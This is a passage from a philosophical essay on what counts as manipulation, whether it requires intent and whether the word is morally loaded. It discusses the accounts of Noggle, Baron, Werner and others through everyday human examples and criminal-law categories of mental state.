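# What counts as manipulation: whether it requires intent and whether the word already condemns

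## What is in dispute when people speak of manipulation

Moral philosophers use "manipulation" to mean a way of influencing what other people think, feel or do that is neither plain argument nor plain force. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first English record of this use to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s, with little more until the 2000s. People who write about manipulation disagree especially about whether someone can manipulate another person without meaning to, and whether calling an act manipulation already amounts to calling it wrong.

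An everyday case shows how both disagreements arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Tonya, the target, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, the influencer, who wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons without success, and he is not willing to force her. Suppose that she plans a weekend away with friends and he would like her to stay at home. He might exaggerate how dull the trip will be, or nag. He might make her feel guilty for wanting to go (a guilt trip), let her know that he will sulk if she does (emotional blackmail), or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his (gaslighting). Most people would call most of this manipulation, but if Tonya's plan were seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it might not be manipulative at all.

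Philosophers who write about free will also use "manipulation" for something far more drastic. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes neuroscientists who secretly implant a chip in a man's brain and induce desires in him by remote control. The encyclopedia calls such wholesale reprogramming global manipulation, and philosophers use these cases to ask whether someone reprogrammed this way could be free or responsible. Irving does not reprogram Tonya, who can still think for herself and go on the trip. The disputes about intent and wrongness concern ordinary manipulation like his.

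Ordinary manipulation also differs from coercion and rational persuasion. Todd imagines two people who want money from Valerie. Cody threatens her life, which is coercion. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need, which is rational persuasion. Defining manipulation as all influence that is neither of these would include too much. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to influence the other person without threats or arguments, but Todd expects many people to resist calling him a manipulator.

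### Two questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia divides the philosophical work into two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and how to tell. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) presents much the same pair as puzzles. The first is what lies, temptations, insinuations and plays on emotion have in common, since they all seem to be manipulation. The second is what makes manipulation without deceit wrong, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives.

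The answers constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence other than argument and force as manipulation, and who also thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to condemn the cologne. Few would accept that conclusion, and avoiding it means giving up one of the two claims. Much of the argument over definitions follows this pattern. Widening the concept makes it harder to believe that manipulation is generally wrong, while narrowing it excludes cases that everybody recognises as manipulation.

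### What might make an influence manipulative

Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the purest example if it worked as well as people imagine. Conditioning would be another. Noggle retells the story that the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Taken strictly, though, the idea excludes everything Irving does, because Tonya keeps deliberating under all of his tactics. A looser reading would count far too much as manipulation, including Cohen's counterexample of dressing smartly for a job interview. The clothes influence the interviewer without giving her an argument, and nobody normally minds. Some manipulation may also not bypass reason at all. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*,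 borrow a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician learns that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, while caring nothing about it herself. Some readers will think her merely a hypocrite, but if she did manipulate the voters, she did it by giving them good arguments.

A popular refinement defines manipulation as covert influence. In an influential version that Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended in 2019, the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well but guilt trips badly because, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, a person can see exactly what is going on, feel the guilt anyway and act on it. Some defenders reply that the influencer's intention is hidden, but a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone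 does not hide what he wants. Others could reclassify open guilt trips as coercion, but they would then have to treat a reproachful sigh as a kind of force.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception from false beliefs to any faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard for its kind. On this view, a manipulator may, for example, trick the target into guilt that is out of proportion, or into dwelling on something that hardly bears on her choice. Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless jealousy, is the stock example, and Noggle's own definition belongs to this family. Irving's threat to sulk is hard for these accounts to explain. He really will sulk, Tonya knows it, and if she stays at home to avoid a miserable week, she need not have made any mistake. Not every trick is manipulation, either.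 Cohen imagines a grumpy man who wants no conversation and says "No clue!" when a stranger asks whether the street leads to the market, although he knows the answer. He has lied, but it would be odd to say that he manipulated anyone.

Sulking and nagging suggest a third idea, that manipulation is pressure, stronger than argument and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause displeasure, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it. Yet plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Cohen mentions a person who names his preferred option first because he knows that the order affects what people choose. The strength of pressure is also a poor guide to whether it is manipulation or coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over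 your shoes with a rich man who likes toying with people and offers a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, but people call only the threat coercive. However, most writers who take this approach claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

The obvious fix is to combine the accounts and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something close to this in 1978. The combined account covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Felicia Ackerman and Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept. Other philosophers, including Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice, look for the common element in the influencer instead of the influence. On approaches like hers, much depends on the influencer's state of mind.

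### What a manipulator might have to intend

Jongepier and Klenk separate a general requirement, that manipulators be agents who can form intentions and act on them, from more specific requirements that the manipulator have an intention with a particular content. The content matters because two people can argue about whether manipulation must be intentional while having different intentions in mind.

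Suppose Irving sighs and reminds Tonya of everything he has done for her this year. He might intend to get her to stay. He might intend to do so by making her feel guilty. And he might intend her to feel guiltier than she should.

A person can have one of these intentions without the others. Irving could want Tonya to stay, and let his disappointment show in every remark, without having chosen guilt as his method. He could also choose guilt deliberately while sincerely believing that she deserves it. In that case he does not mean to lead her into error, even if her guilt is far out of proportion. So an intent requirement, the claim that nothing counts as manipulation unless the influencer has a certain intention, can be weak or very demanding, depending on the intention. If Irving must intend Tonya to feel more guilt than she should, he can truthfully say "I wasn't manipulating you" as long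 as he thinks she deserves the guilt.

Intending a result is also only one of several attitudes a person can take to it. Criminal lawyers use the term *mens rea* for the state of mind that an offence requires, and the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for criminal statutes in the United States, contains four such states. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, explain them in plain words. One of their examples, two campers whose fire in a dry forest sets the forest alight, will do for all four with small changes:

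- Purpose: the campers light the fire in order to burn the forest.
- Knowledge: they only want a campfire, but they are practically certain that the forest will catch.
- Recklessness: they want a campfire, they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the forest, and they go ahead anyway.
- Negligence: they do not believe that the forest will burn, and they ought to have known better.

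Blame lessens from the top of the list to the bottom. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk. Massachusetts law has a looser standard for recklessness, which requires only that an ordinary person would have recognised the danger. Lay people's use of the terms also shifts. In Mott and Solomon's experiments, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had acted "recklessly" when their instructions also mentioned acting "negligently". Arguments that rest on which of these words sounds right for a manipulator therefore call for some caution.

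Each rung of the ladder describes an attitude to one particular result, and a person can have different attitudes to different results. The reckless campers' purpose is to have a campfire, and they are reckless only about the forest. Likewise, Irving's purpose may be to keep Tonya at home, while he is merely reckless about her guilt: he suspects that he is overdoing it but carries on. Baron's account depends on a combination of this kind. If it never occurred to Irving that he might be overdoing it, he was at most negligent, and it is much less clear that negligence is enough.

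### Acts, successes and characters

"Irving manipulated Tonya" suggests that she stayed. If she laughs at the sigh and leaves, he only tried to manipulate her, though his act was still manipulative. Definitions differ on whether manipulation must succeed. Noggle's requires only an attempt, whereas Cohen quotes one that defines manipulation as "intentionally and successfully influencing someone" by methods that pervert the person's decision-making. The difference seems to matter little for judging Irving, since a guilt trip that fails is open to much the same criticism as one that works. It matters more to anyone who hopes to detect manipulation by its effects, because failed attempts have few effects to detect.

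Manipulativeness, by contrast, is the character trait of being disposed to manipulate. A straightforward person can resort to a guilt trip once, in a bad week, without having the trait. Todd treats acting manipulatively as a display of the vice, which seems too strong for a single lapse like this. But he also describes a case of manipulation without manipulativeness. The neuroscientists with the chip certainly manipulate their victim, yet they may be open with friends and family, and "that manipulative jerk" is the wrong complaint to make about them.

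### Ways of being wrong

Discussions of the evaluation question use several technical terms. A moralised definition makes wrongness part of a word's meaning, as when "murder" is defined as wrongful killing. A thick term both describes and evaluates. In Jongepier and Klenk's example, to call someone kind is to describe her as caring and helpful and also to think well of her for it. An act is pro tanto wrong if it has a feature that always counts against it, though other considerations may outweigh that feature. An act is presumptively wrong, or prima facie wrong, if we should assume it is wrong unless the circumstances show that the objection to it does not apply at all.

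Pro tanto and presumptive wrongness are easy to confuse, and it helps to ask whether any objection remains once the full story is known. A woman who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a stranger needs driving to hospital does the right thing, but the promise still counted, and she would have done better to keep it had an ambulance been on hand. Taking a coat from a restaurant hook looks wrong too, until it turns out that the coat is one's own, and then there is nothing left to outweigh. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, Irving has a reason to look for an honest method however good his cause. If it is only presumptively wrong, there may be occasions on which he has no such reason. (Usage varies: Todd applies "prima facie wrong" to anything that is permissible only with an excuse or a justification.)

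Someone who thinks "manipulation" is a thick term can still allow that manipulating is sometimes permissible. Jongepier and Klenk point out that manipulation could be bad by definition and still have its badness outweighed. On a fully moralised definition, however, "manipulation" means influence that is wrong on balance, so if Irving was justified, he did not manipulate Tonya.

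## The view that a manipulator must mean to lead someone astray

Noggle's 1996 definition has a very demanding intent requirement. Irving's guilt trip is manipulation only if he is trying to make Tonya feel guiltier than he himself thinks she should. Some people therefore don't count as manipulative even though most of their acquaintances would call them that. But Noggle had good reasons for adopting the requirement, and the alternatives also have awkward results.

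### Beliefs, desires and emotions as levers

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who operates a machine by its levers. A person's levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever further from its ideal setting.

Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. A lie violates the standard of truth, and a red herring violates the standard of relevance even when it is true. Flooding someone with detail until she loses track of the point can also violate the standard of relevance, as can a charity's silence about how much of its income goes on salaries.

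A person's desires should follow her own judgement of what she has most reason to do, but temptation leads her to want something else. In Noggle's example, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Christ already knows both facts, and Satan is not trying to change what he believes.

Emotions should rest on true beliefs and be of the right kind. When Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, sadness is the appropriate response, but Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Emotions should also draw attention to things in proportion to how much they matter. Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he brings up the layoffs because she is easier to bully into visiting his family when she is anxious.

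### Whose ideals count

People can agree that emotions should fit the situation and still disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, so Noggle has to say which standard applies. He considers an objective standard, the target's view of what would be ideal for her, and the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the target.

Noggle doubts that every emotion has an objective standard, or that anyone could write down a rule for which facts are relevant to which decision. The problem with using the target's view as the standard is that the influencer may not know it. If Peter's opinion about the right amount of anger settled the matter, Paul might manipulate him and have no way of telling. Noggle thinks it makes little sense to prohibit something that people can't tell they are doing. An influencer does at least know what he himself considers true, relevant and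 appropriate.

Noggle's other argument compares manipulation with lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely says something false is only mistaken. Noggle thinks manipulation should work the same way, especially since he regards lying as a form of it. Otherwise a person could count as a manipulator for saying something he believed to be true and relevant.

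One of his footnotes contains a case that suits the comparison. Two rivals are at dinner with the person they are both courting. One is a chemist who tends to ramble about his work, which annoys that person. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that it will start him rambling. The chemist may be grateful for the news, and his rival has said nothing false, but it is hard to deny that the rival has manipulated him.

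The definition also explains why the same technique can be manipulative on one occasion and harmless on another, which no list of suspect techniques could do. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a friend will feel as much concern as he thinks their suffering deserves. Noggle calls this a kind of counselling, because the speaker is moving her emotions towards what he considers the ideal. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is practising therapy.

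Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft that accepts most of Noggle's account, describes a father, Mike, who spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel guilty. In one version, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he keeps telling her to return it. In the other, she has booked a trip to Brazil, and he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, although his real objection is the expense. Only the talk about Brazil seems manipulative. But to get that result from Noggle's definition, Barnhill has to add that Mike himself considers the guilt excessive. Plenty of parents in his position would think it fair, and the definition doesn't count them as manipulative.

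### Why leading astray is wrong, and Mills's version

Noggle argues that anyone who reasons is trying to believe what is true, attend to what is relevant and act on her conclusions, and that her emotions attach her to what she cares about. A manipulator tries to thwart all this. Doing so treats her as less than a person, which always counts against the act, though not always decisively. This explanation covers temptation and sulking as well as lies, so it answers Noggle's puzzle about what is wrong with manipulation that involves no deceit. He does not think people have a general unspoken agreement not to manipulate one another, like the agreement to tell the truth that some philosophers think they have, because it would be too hard to know when someone had broken it. He does think that friendship includes such an agreement.

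Noggle writes that leading people away from the ideals is wrong because the ideals really are ideal, yet his definition depends only on what the manipulator thinks is ideal. Suppose that Paul believes Mary's excuse for missing the picnic but talks Peter into being angry with her anyway. Mary made the excuse up, and Peter's anger is just what she deserves. Paul has acted manipulatively but has not led Peter astray. Noggle can say that Paul tried to, and that trying is disrespectful enough, just as lying is when the lie happens to be true. That seems a fair answer, but it places the wrong in the manipulator's attitude and not in anything that happens to the target.

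Claudia Mills had proposed a similar view in a 1995 paper on politics. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. On this view, a candidate who uses a worthless argument manipulates his audience only if he knows it is worthless. Mills's definition depends on what the manipulator knows, while Noggle's depends on what he is aiming at. This will rarely make a difference, since a speaker who knowingly uses a bad argument is usually counting on people to fall for it.

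Her version covers less ground than Noggle's. Satan offers Christ no argument, good or bad. Noggle remarks that such cases are frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped offering reasons altogether. Barnhill adds the case of a house seller who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener. Nobody presents the smell as a reason to buy a house. (A bakery that puts its cookies in an open window does not manipulate passers-by, she thinks, because the smell of a cookie is a perfectly acceptable motive for buying one.)

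### The sincere racist, the principal and Egon

Noggle himself saw the main difficulty. A racist who tries to stir up racial fear in someone else, believing that the fear is justified, is not trying to lead anyone astray, and so on this view does not manipulate. Noggle accepts this. He says the wrong here is racism, and that the sincere racist may even be worse than a cynic who stirs up the same fear without sharing it. For the same reason, he says that a sincere advertiser, a counterexample Gillian Brock had put to him, does not manipulate, and neither do children who sulk because they believe they are owed more attention. He thinks calling such people manipulators would be like calling someone a liar for sincerely preaching that the earth is flat.

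That answer is consistent, and it has some appeal if the racist is warning someone he cares about and regards as one of his own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives an example in which it is harder to accept. A racist school principal is talking to a student from a group with a long history of oppression. He speaks with elaborate condescension to make her insecure and afraid of his own group's power, and he believes she ought to feel this way. In a further version he also wants to stop her thinking clearly, because he believes she ought simply to obey. The philosopher Jason Hanna treats using a tone of voice to deter someone from thinking for herself as a paradigm of manipulation. Yet if the test is what the principal sincerely considers ideal for the student, he has not manipulated her.

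Egon is more extreme. He values only the satisfaction of his own desires, and he is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him best. He deceives people, plays on their feelings or reasons with them, whichever is convenient. Since he never means to move them away from what he considers ideal for them, it seems that on this view he never manipulates anyone. Maria, a character Werner takes from Barnhill's 2014 paper, does not count as a manipulator either, but for a different reason. She is an extreme narcissist with no opinion about what is ideal for other people, so there is no ideal from which she could mean to move them.

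People like Egon may be rare, but Werner places him at the far end of a range that includes most people, whose ideas of what is good for others tend to be biased towards what suits themselves. The stronger this bias, the less often Noggle's definition will apply to them. One would expect the opposite, since self-absorption and lack of concern for others seem typical of manipulators. A defender of the definition might say that manipulation requires a guilty mind, which Egon lacks. Werner answers that ordinary egotists are responsible for what they do, and that their failure to question such convenient beliefs may be part of what makes them manipulative.

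Noggle can answer part of this objection. His ideals were that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow judgement, and emotions should be appropriate. A state of mind can fall short of these ideals and still be good to have. Someone who tells a dying friend a comforting falsehood may think it best that she believe it. But he knows it is false, and Noggle counts every lie as manipulation. By the same reasoning, Egon and Maria manipulate people whenever they lie to them, whatever they think others ought to be like. The principal manipulates the student when he tries to cloud her thinking, if he realises that she will lose sight of facts that matter to her.

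This reply does not work for the principal's attempt to frighten her, because he considers her fear appropriate and, by Noggle's definition, the influencer decides what is appropriate. The reply also makes the definition partly objective, because it holds Egon to a standard of truth that he does not accept for other people's beliefs.

Werner puts the most weight on the opposite kind of case. One day, out of professional habit, the principal is more encouraging and informative than he thinks he should be. He still believes that the student would be better off uneducated, so he has moved her away from what he considers ideal for her. On this view, his helpfulness therefore seems to count as manipulation. The same goes for Egon when sudden sympathy overcomes him and he tells someone the truth.

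These cases are less decisive than they look. Noggle requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and the principal makes no such attempt. At most he knows that his encouragement will have a result he disapproves of, which the Model Penal Code would class as knowledge without purpose. But ordinary manipulators also seldom aim to lead people astray for its own sake. Mike wants his daughter to cancel her trip, and he would be just as pleased if a modest and reasonable amount of guilt were enough. If he still intends her to feel too much guilt, because that is his means, then a principal who deliberately builds up a student's confidence to get her through an exam also intends her to have confidence that he thinks excessive. It is hard to find a reading of "intends" on which the father intends to lead someone astray and the principal does not.

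### Whether any ideal will do

Werner concludes that the definition cannot stay neutral about whether the influencer's ideals are any good, and he has an argument for this that doesn't rely on the cases. Applying the definition requires identifying the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for the target. The principal says that fear is good for the student, but an observer may suspect that this belief has much more to do with his own longing for power. Werner compares this to a book that claims to be a biography of David Hume but matches nothing in Hume's life and a good deal in Aretha Franklin's. At some point such a book is no longer a biography of Hume, and nobody can say where that point lies without some idea of what a decent biography of Hume would contain. Likewise, Werner argues, nobody can tell whether a belief really concerns what is good for the student without judging its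 merits.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than his. A biography of Hume that is full of errors is still about Hume. So an influencer's ideals need not be correct to count as ideals for the target, though they may have to be minimally plausible, and Egon's are not. A racist who warns someone out of sincere but misguided concern for her would still meet this minimum, so Noggle's verdict on him would stand.

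Werner also objects to something Noggle considered a strength of the view. Noggle concedes that outsiders can rarely identify manipulation. If Smith has made Jones angry, they would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Werner notes Kate Manne's point that Noggle objected to the same kind of ignorance in the target's standard, and that his own view shifts it to everyone except the influencer. Noggle therefore recommends teaching people to examine their own intentions and feel guilty about manipulating, rather than using a system of blame and punishment.

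Werner doubts that the definition helps people much in examining their own intentions. Suppose Irving wonders how much guilt would be ideal for Tonya. He could ask how guilty he would want to feel in her place, with his own values, but that ignores how she differs from him. He could ask what she would think right, given her values and commitments, but that would be using her standard, which Noggle rejected. Irving needs an ideal that he endorses and that is also an ideal for Tonya, and Noggle does not say how to balance the two demands. This gap is real, but Irving will not always notice it. For example, when he exaggerates how dull her weekend will be, he knows that he is misleading her.

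### Objective and mixed standards

Hanna would judge the fault objectively, by what is in fact false, irrelevant or inappropriate. In 2015 he suggested that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse. The influencer must intend the influence but need not intend the damage or even be aware of it, so a sincere racist who uses nonrational influence to spread groundless fear is manipulating. Hanna accepts that this means giving up the idea that manipulating and lying belong to the same family, and he argues that a person can manipulate without being culpable.

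His view has problems too. Werner imagines an influencer and a target who both sincerely believe, perhaps after much reflection, that a certain attitude would be ideal for the target. If the influencer helps the target towards it and they turn out to be wrong, then on this view he may have manipulated someone who agreed with him all along. Noggle's doubt about emotions also remains, since there may be no correct amount of annoyance at a cancelled picnic. That doubt is much weaker for beliefs, because few people would say that truth depends on who is speaking. An objective standard may therefore suit some of Noggle's levers better than others.

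Judging by the target's own standard fails in a different way, because manipulators exploit some people's standards. A woman who thinks she deserves to feel guilty about everything could feel any amount of guilt without falling short of her own ideal.

In 2018 Noggle proposed using different standards for individuals and for public policy. Whether a particular person is guilty of acting manipulatively would still depend on what that person thought was ideal. Policy questions, such as whether doctors may use nudges (small changes in how they present a choice, meant to steer patients), would call for objective standards. Werner objects that the word "manipulation" would then have two uses with no systematic link between them.

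Barnhill combines the two kinds of standard in one definition. Her draft keeps the manipulator's ideals and adds a condition about self-interest, which she bases on invented cases about President George W. Bush. In one, his adviser Karl Rove tells him that approving torture and invading Iraq will help him win re-election. Rove knows, in the example, that this is a grossly selfish reason for such decisions, so he is deliberately moving Bush away from an ideal. Barnhill still thinks he is only giving advice. But she calls it manipulation when Dick Cheney gets the same decisions by flattering Bush's image of himself as a tough cowboy. She argues that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically against their interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances, whereas becoming more self-interested usually benefits them. She includes "typically" to allow for cases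 like that of a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, manipulating him for his own good. Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation, and admits that some readers will find these exclusions ad hoc.

If she is right about Rove, meaning to lead someone astray is not sufficient for manipulation, whether or not it is necessary. Her condition is also partly objective, because people's interests do not depend on what an influencer thinks they are. Her 2014 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, does not include the word "intentionally" or specify that the ideals are the manipulator's own, and she suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts. Werner still lists her among those who combine some kind of guilty mind with further conditions.

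### Mistakes in place of ideals

Noggle has since recast his theory. In 2020 he described manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. He restated the account in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

The new wording also covers pressure, such as Irving's threat to sulk. If Tonya gives in against her own judgement of what is best, she acts from weakness of will, which Noggle also counts as a mistake. Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works this way, and Tonya might also give in without making a mistake.

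The two formulas differ over intent. An attempt requires someone who is trying to bring something about. Influence that operates by inducing a mistake seems to require only the influence and the mistake, so a person could exert it without realising that it was a mistake. The wording also leaves open whose view decides what counts as a mistake. Werner finds the 2020 version neutral on that point, but he notes that Noggle called it an extension of his earlier account, not a revision, which may mean that the manipulator's own view still decides. The sincere racist's case depends on this. The fear he spreads is a mistake by any defensible standard, and his influence operates by inducing it, so he is innocent of manipulation only if Noggle still requires him to think it a mistake himself.

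## Baron's account: a vice of character, and an aim pursued recklessly

Noggle defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do to the target's mind. Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) examines the character trait rather than the act. In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), she turned to single acts and argued that a manipulator needs only to pursue an aim recklessly, a much weaker requirement than Noggle's. A father who makes his daughter feel guilty about a holiday could meet it even if he considers the guilt fair, though whether he does depends on what he has to be reckless about.

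### Steering people too much and too little

Aristotle held that a virtue of character lies between two vices, an excess and a deficiency. Courage lies between rashness and cowardice, and generosity between wastefulness and stinginess. He thought a good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, over the right things, at the right time and for the right length of time, so having the virtue sometimes means being very angry rather than moderately angry. A person can also have too much of a temper in several ways, such as flaring up over nothing or staying angry for years.

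Baron applies this model to influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the virtue concerns how far to try to influence other people's conduct, as well as whom to influence, how, when and for what sorts of ends. Manipulativeness is the excess. The person at the other extreme keeps helpful advice to himself, or lets a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him.

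Without a deficiency, the model would imply that the best people are those who leave everyone else alone. The host who watches his guest hunt for the car keys isn't manipulating him, and may tell himself that he is respecting the man's choices. But most people would think worse of him than of a host who argued with the guest or refused to hand over the keys. Baron takes seriously the idea that people can go too far in avoiding manipulativeness, so her model needs to include that mistake.

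The excess can be hard to recognise too. A hostess whose parties everyone loves might tell a shy guest, not quite truthfully, that someone across the room is dying to meet him, and let a couple know how crushed she will be if they leave before midnight. Her friends might call her charming, or a born organiser. Baron discusses flagrant manipulators but also forms of manipulativeness that some people regard as virtuous, and hers might be one. On Baron's model, she is manipulative if she is too inclined to manage people, and one evening may not be enough to tell.

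Dunstan's doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which defends a version of Noggle's theory, quotes more of Baron's description of the excess. The manipulative person is "too ready to think it appropriate" to orchestrate things so that others do what he wants. Even when it is appropriate, he is "too ready to employ means that should not be employed". So he can go wrong about whether to steer someone or about how to do it. A mother who quietly arranges for her grown son to keep meeting people in the career she prefers makes the first mistake, even if every introduction is pleasant and honest. A host who invents a police checkpoint to get someone's car keys, when asking would have worked, makes the second.

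The words "think it appropriate" separate Baron's account from that of Noggle, whose manipulator always acts against a standard he himself holds. Baron's manipulative person may believe that everything he does is fine. His fault can lie in that belief, because he misjudges when other people's decisions are his business. Egon, who is convinced that others are at their best when they serve him, has this vice to an extreme degree.

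### The variety of means, and the single act

Baron's varied examples include lies and false promises, browbeating, and changing the target's circumstances or influencing the people around her rather than acting on her directly. Baron also holds that slight dishonesty can make a display of emotion manipulative. Someone who cries because she is upset is not manipulating anyone, but she has arguably started to if she lets the sobs go on a little longer than they otherwise would because her husband has come in and looks ready to give in.

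Noggle could agree about the sobs, since they give a false impression of how upset she is. Browbeating is harder for his account to cover, because a man can wear his brother down until the brother gives in to get some peace, with no false belief or misplaced emotion.

Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron for the view that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. That view is a good reason to study the character trait before the acts. A stingy man's acts also vary: he undertips, arrives at dinner without a bottle, and remembers who ordered dessert. They belong together because of his character. Similarly, false promises and browbeating may have little in common except that people who are too ready to steer others resort to both.

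Having the trait does not settle whether a particular act was manipulative, though. A straightforward person can lapse, and a thoroughly manipulative person often asks for things openly. A manipulative act therefore can't be defined as whatever a manipulative person would do. Defining the trait as a tendency to perform manipulative acts is more promising, but it leaves open what makes an act manipulative. In describing the excess, Baron mentions means that people should not use but does not specify them. A single act is at most evidence of the trait, and weak evidence if the person was desperate or had no other way to be heard.

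### Aim plus recklessness

Baron drew on criminal law to describe the act of manipulation. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists ethics and the philosophy of criminal law as her specialities, along with papers on excuses, self-defence and negligence. In the passage from the 2014 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, the manipulator combines "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants" with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The encyclopedia presents this as an alternative to views that require an intention to lead the target astray, and describes Baron's reasons as compelling.

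A defender of her position could argue that manipulation has to involve an aim of some kind, because people constantly influence one another without trying to. Dunstan mentions a handsome man walking down the street, who makes some of the people he passes envious and attracts others. He is not manipulating any of them. Baron makes the related point that coercion requires a coercer, so a falling tree can trap a man without coercing him.

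The aim is not enough, however, since anyone who asks a colleague to swap shifts has an aim of this sort. If he manipulates her, it must be because of how he pursues it. Noggle would say that he has to be trying to spoil her beliefs, desires or emotions. But few people who pester a colleague about a shift are trying to do that. Dunstan finds it much more realistic to think of most manipulators as having a goal and using whatever tactic seems to work. If manipulation required an intention to distort the target's reasoning, the people who think least about other people's reasoning would be the hardest to accuse of it. It is more plausible that a manipulator need not want to distort anything, as long as the risk of doing so does not deter him.

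Dunstan reaches a similar position by drawing on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes a liar, who knows that what he says is false, from a bullshitter, who does not care whether it is true. Dunstan thinks manipulators can also be careful or reckless. In his example, a customer asks a waiter, John, whether the vegetable soup is vegan. John doesn't know, but the restaurant is busy, so he says yes in order to take the order and move on. Later he realises that the soup contains butter. He did not lie, since for all he knew the soup was vegan. Dunstan still counts this as manipulation, and he amends Noggle's definition to include it.

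This example is not ideal, because John hardly cares what the customer orders. He is reckless about the truth, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word for what he did to her. Suppose instead that the manager wants the soup gone by closing time, and John calls it vegan to sell her a bowl. The word fits much better, because John is steering her towards something he wants. The comparison suggests that Baron is right to require an aim as well as recklessness.

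Counting reckless influence as manipulation also changes what people owe one another. On Noggle's definition, you avoid manipulating others as long as you are not trying to lead them astray. Dunstan concludes that his own version gives people a positive obligation to avoid manipulation, so anyone who tries to influence someone else must take some care over how they do it. He thinks this captures complete narcissists better than Noggle's definition does. Maria can't try to lead other people away from her ideals for them, because she has none, but she can fail to care what she is doing to them.

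### One conversation and four states of mind

Helen and her brother Mark have inherited their father's house, and she wants him to agree to sell it. Mark worries about money. Late one evening she starts talking about the roof, the tax bill and a neighbour who fell behind with his payments and lost everything. Her aim is to get Mark's signature, but he might sign in a panic, without thinking about whether he wants to sell. Her attitude to that possible result could take any of the four forms in the Model Penal Code.

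Helen might want him to panic, and bring up the neighbour because she knows he agrees to things when he is frightened. She would then be frightening him on purpose, and Noggle and Baron can both call it manipulation, at least if she thinks the panic is more than the facts justify.

Helen might instead act with knowledge. She would prefer Mark to stay calm, and she neither relies on his panic nor enjoys it, but after forty years she is practically certain that the story about the neighbour will set it off, and she tells it anyway. It is unclear whether this is manipulation on Noggle's definition, which requires an attempt to lead someone astray, because Helen is not attempting to frighten Mark.

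Perhaps she is not certain. She notices that Mark has gone quiet and thinks he may no longer be taking in the figures, but she carries on because he seems close to agreeing. She does not intend to cloud his judgement, but she has seen the risk and decided that the signature matters more. That is reckless, so by Baron's formula she is manipulating her brother.

Finally, the risk might never occur to her. She thinks they are having a sensible talk about costs, though anyone watching Mark's face would have known otherwise, and she should have too. That is negligence, which the formula doesn't cover. Mark can complain that she was insensitive, but "manipulative" is a harsher charge, and it seems wrong if she is horrified when he tells her how the evening felt.

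Baron's line therefore falls between recklessness and negligence. Purpose and knowledge must count as well, or Helen could escape the charge by being more calculating. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, purpose or knowledge is enough for an offence wherever recklessness is. A person can also cross the line during a conversation. If Helen is oblivious at first, but then sees Mark's face and presses on, her tactlessness becomes manipulation.

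### What the manipulator is reckless about

The campers' recklessness put the forest at risk, but if we know only that Baron's manipulator pursues his goal recklessly, we don't yet know what he is risking.

One possibility is that he risks harming the target, but that would exclude manipulators who take care to avoid harm. Suppose Helen has confirmed with an accountant and a solicitor that selling is plainly in Mark's interest. She runs very little risk of harming him, but frightening him into signing would still be manipulative.

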